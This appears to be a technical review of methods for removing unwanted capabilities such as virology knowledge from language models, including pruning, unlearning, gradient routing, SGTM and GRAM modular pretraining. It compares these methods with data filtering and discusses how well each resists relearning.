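*Dissecting Language Models* (2024) introduced selective pruning, which deletes neurons that matter much more for the unwanted capability than for the model's other work. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), the method scores each neuron using four statistics of its activations on text to be forgotten and text to be retained. In a simplified version with one statistic, the score would be a neuron's average activity on virology text divided by its average activity on other text. A neuron with averages of 10 and 1 would score 10. A neuron with averages of 10 and 8 would score 1.25, and the method would keep it because deleting it would do too much damage to the model's other capabilities.

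The second neuron may still contribute to virology, so keeping it could leave some of the capability in place, but deleting it harms other skills. Some neurons in the parity networks likewise served two unrelated families of tasks. Self-repair is another difficulty, since a backup part may take over when the main one is removed.

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) cite *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) for the finding that models pruned to remove a concept can relearn it very quickly. They suggest that the exact subnetwork for a task may be too hard to identify after training, given the modest success of circuit discovery. *Roots Beneath the Cut* (2026) found that pruning a concept from image generators can also leave recoverable traces of it.

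Many newer methods change weights instead of deleting them, but they often hide knowledge too. *Erase or Hide?* describes neurons that learn to suppress the answers the model was meant to forget, while the knowledge itself stays in the model. Retraining can bring the answers back just by weakening those neurons.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) gives a more geometric explanation. A model's activations vary a lot along a few dominant directions and only slightly along many minor ones. Retraining reverses the changes unlearning makes to the dominant directions more easily than those it makes to the minor ones. The paper's method therefore targets the minor directions, and retraining recovered less knowledge about biology and cybersecurity than it did with existing methods.

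Relearning is still a problem for new methods. *BLADE* (2026) proposes one and tests it on models with one billion and three billion weights. Both it and a strong competitor did worse after a single pass of training on the forgotten material. Some of this decline may be ordinary learning, because the retraining used the same material as the test.

These methods can still be useful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that unlearning can make models safer but also prevents some good uses of the removed capabilities. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) is more pessimistic about using unlearning to control capabilities, partly because the same knowledge can be harmful in one context and useful in another, but recommends it as one safeguard among several.

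### Keeping only the wanted part

A developer who wants a model for a single task could extract the part that does it and discard the rest. The developer would then not need to find every part that contributes to a dangerous capability. But they would have to know that the extracted part doesn't contain that capability, and researchers have hardly tested this.

Michaud and colleagues tested their pruned versions of Llama only on Python, and Martin and colleagues tested their translation models only on translation. We therefore don't know whether either kind of model had lost its knowledge of virology, or how much training would bring it back.

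There is some reason to expect that the removed capability would come back with little training. If the weights that gave the pruned models their head start on Python also contain remnants of other subjects, the models would have a head start on relearning those subjects too. Someone could test this by taking a pruned model and a new model that is equally good at Python, and training both on the same chemistry texts. If the pruned model learned chemistry much faster, it had probably kept some knowledge of chemistry through the pruning.

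Michaud and colleagues tested for the unwanted skill in their parity networks and found that pruning removed it reliably only after extra training. In larger models, the wanted skill may depend on the unwanted knowledge. For example, a model that translates scientific papers well needs a lot of virology vocabulary.

### Routing the gradients

Developers who control training can decide in advance where in the network a capability will form. With gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced, they do this by changing how training adjusts the weights.

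In an ordinary training step, the model processes an example and makes a prediction. The training software then works backwards from the error and calculates a gradient for each part, which indicates how changing that part's output would change the error. Gradient routing multiplies these gradients by mask values that depend on the example:

gradient at a part = sum, over the later parts that read it, of (mask value × gradient at the later part × effect of this part on the later part).

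The masks determine which weights learn from each example. A mask value of 1 gives ordinary training, and a value of 0 blocks the gradient. The masks don't affect the prediction, so the whole model still processes every example.

Cloud and colleagues tested this on a transformer with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. The unwanted stories were those that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, about a fifth of the total. The procedure has three steps:

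1. Add extra neurons to some of the layers.
2. Train the model from scratch. On selected words in the unwanted stories, let the extra neurons learn normally but greatly reduce learning in the original neurons of those layers, or even reverse it.
3. Delete the extra neurons, then train briefly on the other stories to repair the damage.

They compared gradient routing with filtering, which leaves the labelled stories out of the training data. When every unwanted story had a label, filtering was the most robust to retraining on 64 forest stories, and gradient routing did only about as well as RMU once they allowed for its weaker general performance. When some of the labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the capability than filtering did, both before and after retraining. It also made the model worse at the other stories, and the harm grew with the amount of text they routed.

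### Why unlabelled examples end up in the same place

Cloud and colleagues use what they call absorption to explain how a method that uses labels can do better than deleting the labelled data. Once the chosen neurons have learned something from labelled examples, they also help with similar unlabelled ones. The error on the unlabelled examples is then small, so the other neurons tend to learn less of the same thing.

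A model with two weights, p and q, illustrates this. On the unwanted subject, its output is p + q, and the right output is 1. The developer will delete q after training. Labelled examples change only q, while unlabelled ones change both weights. Each change is half of the current error.

| Example | Error before the change | p afterwards | q afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 0 |
| Labelled | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
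| Labelled | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Unlabelled | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

The error is now 0, so further unlabelled examples change nothing, and deleting q leaves an output of only 0.125. Filtering would remove the labelled examples, so p would learn only from the unlabelled ones, reaching 0.5 after the first and getting closer to 1 with each further one. But if the unlabelled example had come first in the routed model, p would have ended at 0.5.

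Absorption also requires q to be active on unlabelled examples. In DEMix, an older design, each layer has a separate MLP for each kind of text and uses only one at a time. Unlabelled forest stories went to the MLP for ordinary stories, which therefore learned about forests without the forest MLP. Deleting the forest MLP then removed none of the model's ability on forest stories unless every forest story had a label.

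In a larger test, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream in a model with 303 million weights. The output words most aligned with that dimension also included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, so the dimension had come to represent related concepts that had not been labeled.

They also routed 20 words about viruses and cells to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 700 million weights. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.94, more than the 1.69 increase on virology. They then trained the model briefly on ordinary text and two virology documents. The lowest virology loss after that was still 0.18 above its original value, while the loss on ordinary text was only 0.03 above. The difference remained when they ignored the 20 routed words. This is evidence that the neurons held more virology than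 anything else, but without a filtered model to compare against, it doesn't show how close the method came to full removal.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called SGTM (selective gradient masking). It directly blocks changes to weights instead of blocking gradients on their way back through the network. Gradients therefore still reach earlier layers, and less of the unwanted subject gets into the other weights. In their Wikipedia model, the chosen weights belong to 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons and one of the 32 attention heads in each layer.

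| Training text | How the model runs | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Normally | Only the chosen weights |
| Labelled as another subject | With the chosen weights set to zero | All the others |
| Unlabelled | Normally | All |

While the model trains on other subjects, the developer sets the chosen weights to zero so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero permanently.

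Shilov and colleagues first tried to remove Spanish from models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left some of the Spanish unlabelled and calculated how much of it the remaining weights had learned. In one run, those weights learned as much from 144 million unlabelled tokens of Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, or about 0.7%. In the largest of these models, which had 64 million weights, this share stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. The share was higher in smaller models.

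Shilov and colleagues also looked for direct evidence of absorption. With all the masks switched off, they calculated how much each story would change each group of weights, relative to the size of those weights. Spanish stories would mostly change the chosen weights, and English stories the others. This fits the explanation, although the other weights would still change by similar amounts for both languages. They suspect that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

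The Wikipedia experiment is a more realistic test because an article about medicine or chemistry may contain biology without having a biology label. The experiment compares SGTM with a weak filter, which leaves out only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also leaves out medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table gives the compute penalty, which is how much less training an ordinary model would need to do equally well. The penalty should be large for biology, the capability being removed, and small for everything else.

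| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models did better than the ordinary model on general knowledge because they received the same amount of training on fewer subjects. SGTM removed slightly more biology than either filter and kept more medicine and chemistry than the strict filter. But its 38% penalty on related subjects is a large loss for anyone who wants a useful medical assistant.

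In the relearning test, SGTM needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with the ordinary model, the same as the strictly filtered model and slightly more than the weakly filtered model's 85 million. By the DeepMind standard, its ratio is about 1. SGTM's slightly worse general knowledge might have slowed its relearning, so Shilov and colleagues also compared it with partly trained filtered models whose general knowledge was no better. SGTM still took about as long to catch up as the weakly filtered model. However, its loss on biology fell faster at the start, so some of its biology knowledge was probably hidden rather than removed.

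The model that passed this test was poor at biology even before deletion, with a penalty of 85%, because only a small group of weights could learn from the labelled articles. This matters to a developer who also wants to offer the complete model to trusted researchers, but not to one who just wants a model without biology. A looser version, in which labelled biology could also change the embeddings and some of the other MLP weights, had a penalty of 30% before deletion and 88% afterwards. The relearning test used the stricter version, so it is less certain how the looser one would compare with filtering.

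### Several removable modules in one model

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a method called GRAM for developers who want several versions of a model. Each MLP gets a large core and a small extra module for each restricted subject:

MLP output = core output + m₁ × output of module 1 + m₂ × output of module 2 + …

Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The core always runs. When the model trains on virology, the virology module is on and always learns from the text, while the core and the rest of the model learn from it only some of the time. When the model trains on general text, one randomly chosen module is sometimes on, so that the core learns to work both with and without the modules.

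Roland and colleagues first trained models with about 26 million weights on children's stories and made four story topics removable. They measured the compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training that would give the same result, so a ratio of 0.95 is a 5% penalty. They compared GRAM with separate filtered models, DEMix, and MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted topics.

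| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM comes very close to filtering, while retraining almost completely undoes MaxEnt. Even the filtered models score 0.78 on topics they never trained on, presumably because children's stories on different topics have much in common.

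These results depend heavily on how much the core learns from restricted text. In another set of runs, Roland and colleagues varied how often this text could change the core. When it never could, the model scored 0.78 on the removed topics after retraining, but only 0.88 on the topics they kept. When it always could, the two scores were 0.97 and 1.04, so the model was better at the kept topics, but retraining restored almost everything it had lost on the removed ones. Anyone using GRAM therefore has to trade performance on the kept topics against how well the removal withstands retraining.

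They then trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, computer code and scientific papers, plus 40 million tokens from each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM again performed about as well as filtering, whether tested on general text, the subjects it kept or the subjects it removed. The two methods continued to perform similarly in models with up to five billion weights, and with both, the removed subject became harder to recover as the models grew.

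The relearning test here was much smaller than the one on the Wikipedia models. For each removed subject, the retraining used about half a million tokens, 1.3% of what the 800-million-weight models had originally trained on, and repeated them up to 200 times. GRAM resisted this retraining about as well as filtering did. But the test shows what someone could recover with little data, not what it would take to restore the capability completely. Roland and colleagues expect that with much more data, even filtered models would partly learn the missing subject.

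### Compared with filtering the data

To produce a single model that lacks a given capability, filtering the training data is simpler than SGTM and may be better. It needs no special training method, and in the Wikipedia experiment the filtered models had better general knowledge than models trained with SGTM for the same amount of computation. Filtering also comes closest to the DeepMind standard by design, because a perfectly filtered model has never trained on the subject.

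Filtering requires a new training run for each version of a model that a developer wants. Roland and colleagues compared five versions, one without any of the four restricted subjects and four with one subject each. Filtering took five training runs to produce them, while GRAM needed only one. A GRAM model with four modules can be run in 16 combinations, and switching on several modules together did not reduce the model's performance on the individual subjects.

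Another single-run method gave similar results. It trains a core model on filtered data, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on called a LoRA adapter for each restricted subject. Removing the adapters leaves exactly the filtered model, so if the labels are right, the core has no knowledge of the restricted subjects to recover. Performance dropped when several adapters were on at once.

The best argument for routing is that some labels are usually wrong. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that finds 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flags is harmless. Filtering with it would remove over 8% of the training data. When Roland and colleagues removed half the labels from the data for a 400-million-weight model, the compute ratio on the restricted subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters. GRAM was slightly worse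 on general text, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

That is a large difference, but the test probably overstates how well GRAM would work in practice. The unlabelled half came from the same collections as the labelled half, so the modules had already learned from very similar documents. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual documents, and the modules may not absorb those. The Wikipedia experiment is better evidence because its labelling errors were natural, and SGTM's advantage over the weak filter was smaller there.

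None of these results comes from a model as large as the ones leading companies deploy, and most of them measure how well a model predicts text, which is only a rough guide to what someone could do with the model. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. With either filtering or routing, a user can still put the missing information into the prompt.

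### Removing a part that could not run alone

GRAM's modules are removable, but they aren't standalone subnetworks. The virology module only adds a correction to the output of the core MLP. It gets its inputs from the shared embeddings and attention layers and needs later layers to turn its output into words, so its millions of weights wouldn't form a working model if someone copied them into a separate file.

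This dependence is useful because the virology module can use the grammar and general science that the core has learned, and 40 million tokens are enough to teach it the rest. DEMix gives each subject an MLP that has to work without a shared core, so each MLP must learn basic language from its own small share of the data. Roland and colleagues attribute DEMix's very low scores to this.

With the modules set to zero, the rest of the model must still do everything that users need, so it has to work as a standalone subnetwork. Training has to prepare it for that. When Roland and colleagues switched on a random module for every piece of general text, the rest of the model came to depend on the modules, and its compute ratio without them was 0.79, compared with 0.98 when no modules were on during general text. MatFormer's training also prepares its smaller models to run alone, by repeatedly running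 them without the extra neurons, but it doesn't direct any particular subject into those neurons.

Deleting a part that isn't extractable can therefore still remove a capability. Deleting an extractable part may fail to remove it, because the network may contain a second copy, as Csordás and colleagues' addition networks mostly did. The only way to find out whether a capability is gone is to test the remaining network and measure how much training it takes to bring the capability back.
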